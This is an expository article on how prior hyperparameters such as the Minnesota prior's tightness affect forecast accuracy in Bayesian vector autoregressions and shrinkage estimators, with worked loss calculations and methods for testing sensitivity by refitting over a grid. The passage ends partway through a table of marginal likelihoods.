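# How much prior settings matter for forecast accuracy in Bayesian shrinkage models

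## Bayesian forecasts, shrinkage and the settings a forecaster chooses

Bayesian forecasting predicts future values of a series by combining past data with assumptions that the forecaster states beforehand as probabilities. Economists use it for quantities such as growth, inflation and unemployment, where a model may have hundreds of unknown coefficients and only a few decades of data. To keep such a model usable, the forecaster assumes that most coefficients lie near simple values, often zero. This assumption pulls the estimates towards those values, an effect known as shrinkage. The forecaster must choose how strong the shrinkage is, and researchers who study prior sensitivity examine how much that choice affects the forecasts.

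### From prior to forecast

The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the model's unknown parameters that expresses what the forecaster believes before looking at the data. The likelihood is the density that the model gives to the observed data at each possible value of the parameters. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution over the parameters. In the notation of Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, with parameters θ and data y up to period T,

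$$p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y_{1:T})}.$$

A forecast needs one more step. Each value of θ implies a distribution for the next observation, and the predictive distribution averages over them, weighting each by its posterior density:

$$p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T})=\int p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y_{1:T})\,p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})\,d\theta.$$

Its spread therefore reflects both future shocks and the forecaster's uncertainty about the parameters.

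Here is an invented example, small enough to work by hand. A forecaster measures quarterly growth as a deviation from its long-run average, and assumes that next quarter's deviation equals β times this quarter's plus a random shock with a standard deviation of one percentage point. There are 20 past quarters. Their squared deviations sum to 20, and ordinary least squares, which uses no prior, gives β = 0.6. The prior on β is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation λ. The posterior mean is then

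$$\hat\beta(\lambda)=\frac{20\times0.6}{20+1/\lambda^{2}}.$$

With λ = 1 the estimate is 0.57, close to least squares, and with λ = 0.2 it is 0.27. If growth is now two points above average, the forecast for next quarter is 1.14 points above average with λ = 1 and 0.53 with λ = 0.2. The predictive standard deviations are similar, at 1.09 and 1.04. Both forecasts use the same data and equation, so the difference between them comes entirely from λ.

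A number like λ is a hyperparameter, meaning that it sets the shape of the prior and does not appear in the likelihood. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2012) use this definition in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, but call the distinction between parameters and hyperparameters mostly fictitious and a matter of convenience. A forecaster can also put a prior on λ and estimate it along with β. This is called a hierarchical prior, and it still requires the forecaster to choose the prior on λ.

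### Vector autoregressions

Most of the evidence on prior sensitivity in forecasting comes from the vector autoregression, or VAR, which Christopher Sims brought into macroeconomics in 1980. A VAR predicts each of several series from past values of all of them. With n variables and p lags,

$$y_t=b+B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\Sigma),$$

where y_t lists the variables in quarter t, b holds the intercepts, each B is an n × n table of coefficients, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the shocks.

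The number of coefficients grows with the square of n. Chan, Jacobi and Zhu (2018), in *How Sensitive Are VAR Forecasts to Prior Hyperparameters?*, give a modest example. Four variables with four lags need 17 coefficients per equation and 68 in all, plus 10 free terms in Σ, and a macroeconomist typically has fewer than 300 quarterly observations to estimate them from. Estimation is difficult but possible at that size. The largest model in the study by Giannone and colleagues has 22 variables and five lags, which makes 111 coefficients in every equation. Their first estimation sample contains only 64 quarters, so least squares has no unique solution.

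Before Bayesian VARs, the usual remedy was to leave variables out. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, argued that this amounts to holding extreme beliefs. Including a variable in the ordinary way implies that the economist knows nothing about its coefficient, while excluding it implies certainty that the coefficient is exactly zero. Shrinkage lets an economist express the belief that a variable probably matters a little, by including it with a prior that keeps its coefficient near zero unless the data strongly support another value. Forecasters with far larger data sets still rely on shrinkage. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, predicted US unemployment using deep neural networks and many predictors, and found that shrinkage was essential while nonlinearity added little.

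### The Minnesota prior

Litterman developed the standard shrinkage prior for VARs, and it carries the name of the state where he worked, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The Minnesota prior centres every equation on a random walk, in which the best guess for next quarter is this quarter's value. So the coefficient on a variable's own first lag has a prior mean of one, and all the other lag coefficients have a prior mean of zero. The settings enter through the standard deviations. For the coefficient on lag l of variable j in the equation for variable i,

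$$\text{s.d.}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\lambda}{l^{\,d}} & \text{if } i=j,\\[3mm] \theta\,\dfrac{\lambda}{l^{\,d}}\,\dfrac{\hat\sigma_i}{\hat\sigma_j} & \text{if } i\neq j.\end{cases}$$

The parameter λ sets the overall scale. The factor θ, between zero and one, tightens the prior on other variables' lags, because a series usually depends more on its own past than on other variables. The exponent d sets how fast the prior tightens at longer lags. Litterman used d = 1, so the fourth lag gets a quarter of the first lag's standard deviation. The ratio of σ̂ terms only corrects for units. Without it, the tightness of a prior on the effect of output on interest rates would depend on whether output was measured in dollars or billions of dollars. Litterman calculated each σ̂ from the residuals of a regression of the variable on its own past.

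With his values of λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.2, the coefficient on a variable's own first lag has a prior standard deviation of 0.2 around one, and the coefficient on its own fourth lag has a prior standard deviation of 0.05 around zero. For another variable with shocks of equal size, the standard deviations are 0.04 for the first lag and 0.01 for the fourth, so the prior holds the fourth-lag coefficient tightly near zero.

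A smaller λ means stronger shrinkage. As λ approaches zero, the forecasts approach those of the random walk, and as λ grows without limit, they approach those of least squares. Some papers report the variance λ², written here as κ, so the κ of 0.04 in the work of Chan and colleagues is a λ of 0.2.

Versions of the Minnesota prior differ in more than λ. Chan and colleagues centre all coefficients on zero because they forecast growth rates and other series that they treat as stationary, for which a random walk is a poor starting point. Giannone and colleagues have no θ, because their prior belongs to a family that makes much of the algebra exact but treats own lags and other variables' lags alike after adjusting for units. They also add two priors on the long-run behaviour of the series, each with its own tightness. Papers that use "the Minnesota prior" are therefore using related but different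 priors, and a λ of 0.2 in one need not have the same effect as a λ of 0.2 in another.

### Settings that govern groups

Besides shrinkage strength, a forecaster can choose a setting that influences how many groups a model sorts its units or periods into. Suppose a forecaster has short series for 50 regions. Estimating one set of coefficients for all regions uses all the data but ignores regional differences. Estimating a separate set for each region allows for those differences but bases each set on very little data. A clustered model is a compromise in which regions in the same group share coefficients and the model infers the groups from the data. Periods can be grouped in the same way, with each group being a stretch of quarters in which one set of coefficients holds.

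The forecaster can fix the number of groups or use a Dirichlet process prior, in which a larger concentration parameter α favours more groups. This choice resembles the choice of λ, since fewer groups mean more pooling of information. But the number of groups changes in whole steps, and a region's forecast can change abruptly when the region switches groups.

### Measuring accuracy

A point forecast is a single predicted value, usually the mean or median of the predictive distribution. A density forecast is the whole distribution. The standard measure for point forecasts is the root mean squared forecast error, or RMSFE:

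$$\text{RMSFE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}.$$

Without the square root, this measure is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). Density forecasts need a measure that accounts for spread, and most studies use the log predictive score, which is the logarithm of the density the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. In the growth example, if growth turns out one point above average, the forecast with λ = 1 scores −1.01 and the forecast with λ = 0.2 scores −1.06, a small advantage for weak shrinkage. If growth instead falls back to its average, the scores are −1.55 and −1.09, a large advantage for strong shrinkage. Because the ranking can change with the outcome of a single quarter, researchers average the scores over many quarters.

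Researchers measure forecast accuracy by recursive out-of-sample evaluation. Giannone and colleagues fitted their models to data from 1959 to 1974, forecast one quarter and four quarters ahead, added the next quarter of data, refitted the models, and continued to the end of 2008. Each forecast therefore used only data from before the quarter it predicted. A researcher can still unintentionally overstate accuracy by trying several values of λ and reporting the one that did best over the evaluation period, since nobody could have known that value in advance. To avoid this, Litterman chose λ using forecasts for 1971 to 1975 and then ran a new comparison on later years.

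The marginal likelihood offers a way to compare settings without a separate evaluation period. It is the density that the model and its prior gave to the whole data set, after averaging over the parameters, and it is the denominator in the formula for the posterior above. Writing γ for the hyperparameters, its logarithm splits into a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid\gamma)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},\gamma).$$

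Each term is a one-step-ahead log predictive score, so choosing γ to maximise the marginal likelihood means choosing the prior with the best record of one-step density forecasts, as Giannone and colleagues point out. This differs from a recursive evaluation in two ways. The sum includes the earliest quarters, when the forecasts depend almost entirely on the prior. It also covers all the series jointly, one step ahead, whereas a central bank may care about inflation a year from now.

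### Estimates, forecasts and accuracy

The demand that researchers show how far their results depend on such choices is older than most of this literature. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that economists fit many models, perhaps thousands, and report the one they like. His example used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression on all the available variables implied that each execution deterred 13 murders. When he let the list of variables vary, an analyst who insisted only on the economic ones could obtain anything from about 26 murders deterred to 12 murders added. Leamer thought an inference was not believable if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it, and that a table with a few alternative specifications hardly helped, because it covered almost none of the possible assumptions. He wanted researchers to report which whole sets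 of assumptions lead to which conclusions.

Dale Poirier wrote in 1988, in a passage that Chan and colleagues quote at the head of their paper, that Bayesians who use subjective priors must report how small changes in the prior affect their results (a local sensitivity analysis) and, where possible, the effect of a wide range of priors (a global one). The choice of prior often matters little in very large samples, which macroeconomists do not have. *Confronting Prior Convictions* (Lopes and Tobias, 2011) illustrates that the Bayesian posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate often converge as data accumulate. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, an essay on what came of Leamer's critique, calls the effect of sensitivity analysis on econometric practice beneficial but not revolutionary. *Posterior Manifolds over Prior Parameter Regions* (Jacobi, Kwok and colleagues,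 2023) reports that Bayesians who check their priors sometimes compute derivatives but more often rerun the model under a few alternative priors.

Leamer was worried about estimates. A forecaster can ask separately whether changing the prior changes the parameter estimates, the forecasts, and the accuracy of those forecasts, and the answers can differ.

Estimates can change a great deal while the quantities computed from them barely change. If two predictors rise and fall together, as macroeconomic series do, the forecast depends almost entirely on the sum of their coefficients, so a change of prior can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the forecast. Chi and colleagues recount an earlier finding that the lasso, a shrinkage method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, forecast about as well as methods that keep every predictor, even though its selection of predictors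 was unstable. Mueller found something similar outside forecasting, in a well-known model of the US economy by Smets and Wouters. Many of the parameter estimates were quite sensitive to the prior, but the prior affected the model's key impulse responses, which trace how the economy reacts to a shock, much less.

Forecasts can change without any clear change in accuracy. Chan and colleagues calculated that raising λ from 0.2 to about 0.22 would lower their forecast of next quarter's GDP growth by 0.026 percentage points. The calculation could not show whether the lower forecast was more accurate, because their forecasts started in 2018 and the paper appeared in May of that year.

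How far a setting moves forecasts does not determine how much it changes their accuracy. Let e be the forecast error under one setting, and suppose another setting moves the forecast by δ. The MSFE then changes by the average of δ² minus twice the average of e × δ. For example, suppose errors are three points in either direction and shifts are 0.3 points. If the shifts are unrelated to the errors, the RMSFE rises from 3 to 3.015, a difference no evaluation of realistic length could detect. If every shift is towards the outcome, the RMSFE falls to 2.7. The forecasts move equally far in both cases, so a study that measures only that movement cannot show whether a setting matters for accuracy.

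Litterman compared his forecasts of growth in real gross national product with a simple guess of no change, using the ratio of their root mean squared errors averaged over eight horizons. Without a prior the ratio was 1.20, worse than guessing no change. It was 0.70 with λ at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.76 with λ at 0.1. In these results, using a prior mattered far more than its exact strength, but the results come from fewer than twenty forecast dates in the early 1970s.

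Even if accuracy were stable across settings, the other two questions would still matter. An economist who wants to interpret a coefficient needs an estimate that changes little with the prior settings. A central bank sets its interest rate using one forecast at one date, so it has reason to want to know whether a slightly different λ would have produced another number, even if the two settings have been equally accurate over thirty years.

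## Why too little and too much shrinkage both cost accuracy

In the growth example, the posterior mean was a fixed fraction of the least squares estimate, 0.95 with λ = 1 and 0.44 with λ = 0.2. Any normal prior centred on zero has this effect on a single coefficient, so choosing λ means choosing the fraction. A short calculation shows how much accuracy is lost when the fraction is badly chosen.

### The loss for one coefficient

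Let b be the least squares estimate of a coefficient β, with error variance s². Suppose that the true coefficients a forecaster meets, across many predictors or many problems, vary around zero with variance v. The forecaster does not know v and uses a prior with variance λ². The posterior mean is then wb, where

$$w=\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+s^2}$$

is the weight on the data. Its error is w(b − β) − (1 − w)β. The first term is sampling error, which shrinkage reduces, and the second is the bias from pulling β towards zero. The two are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is

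$$L(w)=(1-w)^2v+w^2s^2.$$

This loss is lowest at w* = v/(v + s²), which is the weight that results from λ² = v. The best prior is therefore as spread out as the true coefficients are. Its loss, vs²/(v + s²), is smaller than both the loss of least squares, s², and the loss from setting the coefficient to zero, v. At any other weight the excess is

$$L(w)-L(w^*)=(w-w^*)^2\,(v+s^2).$$

Textbooks describe the same trade-off for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to least squares and gives the same estimates as a normal prior. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that as the penalty rises from zero, bias grows and variance falls until every coefficient is zero. The penalty equals the noise variance divided by λ², so a large penalty corresponds to a small λ. At the best setting, bias and variance contribute to the loss in the ratio s² to v. This agrees with *Ridge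 Regression* (2019), where variance makes up most of the loss when there are few predictors relative to observations, and bias makes up most of it when there are many.

Because the excess depends on a squared distance, the loss curve is flat near its lowest point. With s² = 1 and v = 0.25, the best λ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.20. Setting λ 10% too high raises the loss by less than 1%. Larger mistakes cost more, and the cost depends on their direction:

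| Variance of true coefficients (v) | Best λ | Loss at half the best λ | Loss at the best λ | Loss at twice the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When the true coefficients are small relative to the sampling error, a prior that is too loose reduces accuracy more than one that is too tight. In the first row, the best weight on the data is 0.2. Halving λ lowers it to 0.06, and it cannot fall below zero, whereas doubling λ raises it to 0.5. In the last row, the best weight is 0.8, so it can rise by at most 0.2 but fall by as much as 0.8. Halving λ there gives a loss of 1.25, compared with 1 from using no prior. A forecaster unsure of the right λ therefore has reason to err towards a tight prior when the data are weak and a loose one when they are informative. A large VAR on a short sample, with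 many small and badly estimated coefficients, resembles the first row.

### From coefficients to forecasts

Forecast errors also contain the shock to the next observation, which no prior can reduce. If the predictors are uncorrelated and each has variance one, the MSFE is the variance of that shock plus the sum of the losses on all the coefficients. Even a large loss on the coefficients may therefore be a small part of the MSFE.

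With 40 coefficients, v = 0.25, a noise variance of 20 and 20 observations, each coefficient has an error variance of 20/20 = 1, so the first row of the table applies. The MSFE is 20 + 40 × 0.20 = 28 at the best λ and 20 + 40 × 0.3125 = 32.5 at twice the best λ, a rise of 16%. With 200 observations, the error variance falls to 0.1, the data outweigh either prior, and doubling λ raises the MSFE by only 2.3%. With 20 observations and a single coefficient, the rise is about 0.6%, because the prior distorts the coefficient just as much but one coefficient contributes very little to the forecast error.

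The 16% figure is an idealisation, because 40 predictors cannot all be uncorrelated within a sample of 20 observations. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) gives a formula for the prediction error of ridge regression with randomly drawn predictors, at any penalty and any ratio of predictors to observations. The formula describes the limit of very large problems, but it also matched the paper's simulations with samples as small as 20. Applied to the numbers above, it gives a rise of about 6% with 20 observations and about 3% with 200. The 6% is much lower than 16% because 20 observations contain no information about at least 20 combinations of the 40 coefficients, and for those combinations the posterior mean stays at the prior mean whatever λ is. The asymmetry remains, since halving λ raises the error by only about 2% with 20 observations.

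Real predictors are usually correlated in the population too. Dobriban and Wager found that this makes prediction easier but makes the coefficients harder to estimate. When there are as many predictors as observations, the noise variance is one and the penalty is the best one, the MSFE multiplied by the total squared error of the coefficient estimates equals the expected sum of squared true coefficients, whatever the correlations. A model can therefore forecast well even if it estimates the individual coefficients poorly.

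### A prior centred in the wrong place

So far the true coefficients have varied around the prior mean. If they vary around a value at distance d from it, the bias term grows and the loss becomes

$$L(w)=(1-w)^2(v+d^2)+w^2s^2.$$

The best prior variance is now v + d². A forecaster with a badly centred prior should use a looser one, and a forecaster who keeps it tight pays a penalty that rises with the square of the distance. With s² = 1 and v = 0.25 the losses are:

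| Distance of prior mean from centre (d) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 2.76 | 1.31 | 0.81 |

Least squares has a loss of 1 in every row. The loosest prior in the table always beats least squares, but its loss is more than three times the lowest in the row when the prior mean is right. Across the rows, the tightest prior goes from nearly the best to by far the worst.

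The Minnesota prior centers the coefficient on a variable's own first lag at one. That suits the level of output, but for growth rates the coefficient may be nearer 0.3. Suppose an economist applies the prior to growth anyway, with λ = 0.2. If the least squares estimate has an error variance of 0.05, roughly what 20 quarters would give, shrinkage more than triples the expected squared error, from 0.05 to 0.16. More data reduce the added error, but with 200 quarters and an error variance of 0.005, shrinkage still doubles the expected squared error, from 0.005 to 0.01.

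How bad must a prior mean be before shrinkage does harm? Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review an answer that Samaniego and Reneau published in 1994. For a single true value β and a prior mean m, shrinkage beats the unshrunk estimate exactly when

$$\frac{(\beta-m)^2}{s^2}<\frac{1+w}{1-w}.$$

Neath and Langenfeld write that a Bayesian loses only by being both "misguided", with a prior mean far from the truth, and "stubborn", with too much weight on that prior. With a weight of 0.8 on the data, the prior mean can be up to three standard errors from the truth before shrinkage reduces accuracy, but with a weight of 0.2 the limit is about 1.2 standard errors.

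Samaniego tested the idea on 99 students. He asked them to guess the share of pages in an edition of a Somerset Maugham novel that began with a word of six or more letters, and to say how much weight they would give a random sample of ten pages. For 88 of the students, the weighted average of guess and sample had a lower expected squared error than the sample alone. One student guessed 73% when the true share was 30%, but still did better than the sample alone by giving the sample a weight of 0.8.

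A forecaster who is unsure of the prior mean can also use a prior that mixes several candidate centres. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) describes such priors, which give more weight to the centres that fit the data. In its example with two centres, the gain near either one was almost as large as with a prior that used only that centre. A hierarchical prior also gives some protection. Giannone and colleagues note that averaging over λ usually gives the prior fatter tails, which makes the posterior less sensitive to a severe conflict between prior and data.

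### Density forecasts

Giannone and colleagues describe how both too much and too little shrinkage harm density forecasts in a VAR. A dogmatic prior concentrates the forecast density around the value implied by the prior mean, and the outcome often falls where the density is low. A very loose prior leaves so much uncertainty about the coefficients that the density is wide and gives little probability to any outcome, even one near its centre. The marginal likelihood penalises both faults. They factor it into one term that rewards a close fit to the data and another that penalises imprecise forecasts.

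The one-coefficient model shows how far the spread is off. The posterior variance of the coefficient is ws², and this is the uncertainty that enters the predictive distribution. The true expected squared error is L(w). The difference between them is

$$ws^2-L(w)=(1-w)^2\,(\lambda^2-v-d^2).$$

A prior that is too loose therefore overstates the uncertainty, and one that is too tight understates it. With s² = 1, v = 0.25 and a correct prior mean, λ = 1 gives a posterior variance of 0.50, but the true squared error is 0.31. With λ = 0.25, the posterior variance is 0.06 and the true squared error is 0.22. If the prior mean is also off by 1, the posterior variance at λ = 0.25 is still 0.06, but the true squared error rises to 1.11. With normal distributions and known noise, the posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, so it stays the same however wrong the prior mean is.

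The log predictive score penalises a forecast for having the wrong spread as well as the wrong centre. In the idealised case of 40 coefficients and 20 observations, with each predictor one standard deviation from its mean, doubling λ lowers the expected score by 0.085 per forecast and halving it lowers it by 0.036. A prior that is too loose again does more harm than one that is too tight, though this depends on the prior mean being right.

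An interval forecast can score well overall while being less reliable than its stated level. In the word-length experiment, Neath and Langenfeld compared the students' 95% intervals with the standard interval, using a loss that penalizes width and the distance of any miss. The students' intervals did better in 90 of the 99 cases, but 14 of those 90 had less than a 95% chance of containing the truth. The lowest chance was 69%, for a student who guessed 11% and gave the sample a weight of only 0.30.

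### Stein's result

The argument for shrinkage so far has relied on true coefficients that vary around a known centre. In 1956 Charles Stein proved something stronger. When someone estimates three or more unrelated normal means together and adds up the squared errors, another estimator has a lower expected total than the unshrunk estimates for every possible set of true values. James and Stein gave a formula for one in 1961. With p estimates x, each with error variance one, it is

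$$\hat\mu=\left(1-\frac{p-2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x,$$

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared estimates.

George and colleagues trace the formula's Bayesian interpretation to a 1962 paper by Stein. If the true values have variance v around zero, the best weight on the data is 1 − 1/(1 + v), and (p − 2)/‖x‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + v). The James–Stein estimator therefore estimates the strength of the prior from the data, a method known as empirical Bayes. If the true values lie far from zero, ‖x‖² is large and the estimator hardly shrinks, so a badly chosen centre does little harm.

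In a small model, a rough guess at λ can give a lower loss than learning the shrinkage strength from the data, because learning it adds error. Averaged over true values with variance v, the total loss of the James–Stein estimator exceeds that of the best prior by 2/(1 + v), however many coefficients there are. With v = 0.25, this excess is 1.6. Using twice the best λ instead adds 0.1125 per coefficient. For 40 coefficients that is 4.5, so learning from the data is much better. For ten it is only 1.1, and the forecaster would do better to keep the wrong λ. The break-even point is about 14 coefficients when λ is twice the best value and about 64 when it is half the best value.

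*Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) points out that Stein's guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage may not improve the estimate of a particular coefficient. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) shows which estimates it makes worse. Even with the best λ, shrinkage increases the expected squared error of a coefficient that lies more than √(2 + s²/v) standard deviations from the centre. With s² = 1 and normally distributed coefficients, this affects about 1% of them if v = 0.25 and 13% if v = 4. Shrinkage may therefore make the estimates worse for a forecaster who cares about only one equation or predictor.

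Hull and Kolesár also give an example in which the estimates vary in precision. They estimated how much schools in a North Carolina district raised test scores, and shrank the estimates towards the mean. On average, elementary school estimates kept 81% of their distance from the mean, and the mean squared error fell by an estimated 24%. Middle school estimates kept 94%, yet the error fell by 55%, because a few very noisy estimates accounted for much of the original error and the prior shrank those heavily. The average amount of shrinkage can therefore be a poor guide to how much accuracy depends on shrinkage. The benefit is also less certain when the most unusual units are the least precisely measured, as they were among the middle schools.

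A similar theorem holds for density forecasts. Komaki proved in 2001, as George and colleagues recount, that with three or more unknown means a shrinkage prior gives better predictive densities than a flat prior, whatever the true means are. The measure is how far the expected log predictive score falls below that of the true density. The gain in this measure equals a weighted sum of the gains in squared error over a range of sampling variances, so the two theorems hold under closely related conditions.

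Current work on empirical Bayes estimates the prior's whole shape instead of assuming it is normal. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Sharp regret—Hellinger bounds and optimal rates for Gaussian empirical Bayes*, study regret, the extra mean squared error from using a wrong prior instead of the true one. For two normal priors with the same mean, regret is exactly the excess (w − w*)²(v + s²) above. They prove that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order (log n / log log n)²/n when the prior is learned from n noisy estimates and the true values lie in a bounded range. This regret falls almost as fast as the extra error per coefficient from James–Stein, so with many coefficients a flexible prior need not add much more error than a normal one.

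The prior is harder to estimate in regression, because each observation mixes the effects of many coefficients. *Empirical Bayes linear regression in high dimensions* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the prior can still be recovered from slightly fewer observations than coefficients, but that no method can recover it from substantially fewer. Setting λ requires only the prior's variance, which takes less data to estimate than its full shape. So the data can help determine the right amount of shrinkage even when they provide little information about individual coefficients. The theorem assumes that all coefficients come from one distribution and that the noise is independent of the predictors. A VAR meets neither condition exactly, because the coefficients on a variable's own lags differ from those on other variables' lags, and the predictors are past outcomes.

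### When accuracy should depend on the prior

For small changes in λ around its best value, the loss formula gives an approximate rule for equally precise, unrelated coefficients. If E is the total loss on the coefficients at the best λ and σ² is the noise variance, then

$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{MSFE}}{\text{MSFE}}\approx 4w^*(1-w^*)\times(\Delta\log\lambda)^2\times\frac{E}{\sigma^2+E}.$$

The first factor is at most one, which it equals when the data and the prior should get equal weight. It is close to zero when the data are so informative that any reasonable prior gives the same forecast, or so weak that the forecast stays near the prior mean anyway. The last factor is the share of the forecast error that comes from estimating the coefficients. It is large only when a model has many coefficients relative to its observations and the noise is not much larger than their effects. Since neither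 factor can exceed one, changing a well-chosen λ by 10% should raise the MSFE by less than 1% in any model of this kind.

In theory, prior settings should therefore affect forecast accuracy when a model has many coefficients and little data, and the settings being compared differ by a factor of two or more. They should also matter when a tight prior has the wrong mean, even in a model with few coefficients if the mean is far enough off. In a small model with a long sample, nearby settings should give almost the same accuracy. Litterman's early results fit these predictions. Accuracy was the same at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, and errors were much larger without a prior.

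## Testing sensitivity by refitting the model over a grid of settings

The most direct way to find out whether a prior setting affects accuracy is to try several values on past data. A forecaster refits the model under each value, makes the forecasts it would have produced at each date, and compares the errors. This works for any model and needs no special algebra. However, it takes a lot of computing, and the comparison can overstate or understate the setting's importance in several ways.

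### Running the check

A forecaster testing how much λ matters in a VAR should try values evenly spaced on a log scale, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, because the loss of accuracy from a wrong λ depends on its ratio to the best one. The grid should include the forecaster's usual value and extend far enough in both directions for the forecasts to approach those of the prior mean at one end and least squares at the other. *Bayesian VARs* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2012) uses a grid from 0.01 to 5.

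For each λ, the forecaster runs a recursive evaluation, refitting the model at every forecast date, so six values and 200 dates require 1,200 fits. Everything in the prior, including the σ̂ ratios in the Minnesota prior, must also come from past data. Data revisions are harder to handle. Carriero and colleagues used revised figures because the original ones were not available for many of their series. This probably matters less when comparing values of λ than when comparing with published forecasts, since every λ is tested on the same revised data.

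The forecaster then calculates the RMSFE and the average log predictive score for each λ, separately for each variable and horizon, and plots them against log λ. The plots should also show an interval for the difference in accuracy between each setting and a reference setting, such as the usual value. If the curve is flat and the intervals are narrow, accuracy hardly depends on λ over that range.

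Many models provide the predictive distribution only as a set of simulated draws, so the log score needs an approximation. Carriero and colleagues replaced the draws with a normal distribution that has the same mean m and variance V, which gives a score of

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log(2\pi V)+\frac{(y-m)^2}{V}\right].$$

This is easy to compute, but it ignores fat tails. The more common method averages the density over the draws, and it has weaknesses discussed below.

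### Testing the differences

Two values of λ produce forecasts that miss the same shocks in the same quarters, so the forecaster should compare them quarter by quarter. Let d be the squared error under one setting minus the squared error under the other. The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, divides the average of d over P forecasts by its standard error:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\sqrt{P}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

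Here σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of d, which allows for correlation between nearby quarters. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. If forecast errors and the unrelated shifts are again normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3 points, the shifts raise the MSFE from 9 to 9.09. Over 100 quarters, each MSFE has a standard error of about 1.3, but their difference has a standard error of only 0.18. That is still twice the true difference, and the forecaster would need about 1,600 quarters to reduce the standard error to half the true difference. Nearby settings are the hardest to tell apart, because halving the shifts halves the standard deviation of d but divides its mean by four.

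A nonsignificant test result therefore does not mean that the settings are equally accurate. The interval is more informative. In the example, a typical 95% interval after 100 quarters would run from an MSFE 3% lower to 5% higher, which rules out a large difference but leaves open which setting is better.

When forecasts are made h quarters ahead, one shock affects several overlapping errors, so Diebold and Mariano recommended including the covariances between values of d up to h − 1 quarters apart in the variance estimate. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this estimate is frequently negative in samples of realistic size, which leaves the statistic undefined.

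The test also finds too many differences in short samples. An adjustment from 1997 multiplies the statistic by a correction factor and compares it with a t distribution, while newer tests use larger critical values that allow for the error in σ̂. Shin and Schor (2026) compared these versions in *ForeComp*, their paper on the software package of the same name. Their example compares professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US growth with a forecast of no change over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original and adjusted tests both found a significant difference at the 5% level, with statistics of 2.79 and 2.76, but none of the four newer tests did. One newer test gave a statistic of 2.26, which is above the usual critical value of 1.96 but below the 2.64 from its own formula. Shin and Schor recommend the newer tests when the results disagree.

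For density forecasts, researchers run the same kind of test on differences in log scores. Amisano and Giacomini (2005) proposed it in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*. It covers Bayesian forecasts and lets the user give more weight to part of the distribution, such as the tails. Carriero and colleagues treat its results as a rough gauge, because the theory assumes a rolling sample that drops old data as new data arrive, whereas their own sample kept growing. The prior has less influence as the sample grows, so the average score difference combines early quarters, when λ mattered more, with later ones. A plot of the cumulative score difference shows when the gap between two settings emerged.

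If one setting of λ gives narrower densities than another, it may score better in a calm test period only because no large shock arrived. A similar problem affects intervals that outcomes seldom miss. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when a sample is likely to contain hardly any misses, the Diebold–Mariano test nearly always favours the narrower interval, whether or not it is better.

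Diebold complained in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that economists use the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models, when he and Mariano had meant it for comparing forecasts. He thinks simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models, and that holding back data does not even protect well against overfitting, though it may show how forecasts performed historically. On this view, the grid check is a sound way to test whether λ would have changed past accuracy. To judge which prior is better in general, a Bayesian can use the marginal likelihood, which uses the full sample.

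### Settings that interact

Many sensitivity checks change one setting and hold the others at their usual values. This can mislead when two settings have overlapping effects. In the Minnesota prior, the scale for the coefficients on other variables' lags is λ × θ, so a smaller θ can offset a larger λ. These coefficients are the majority in any VAR with more than two variables.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) show the effect in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*. They calculated the marginal likelihood over a grid of both settings for three VARs on US quarterly data from 1970 to 2005. These are some of the results for the five-variable model, with the marginal likelihood in powers of ten:

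| λ | θ | Fall in log₁₀ marginal likelihood from its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.21 |
| 0.40 | 1 | about 8 |

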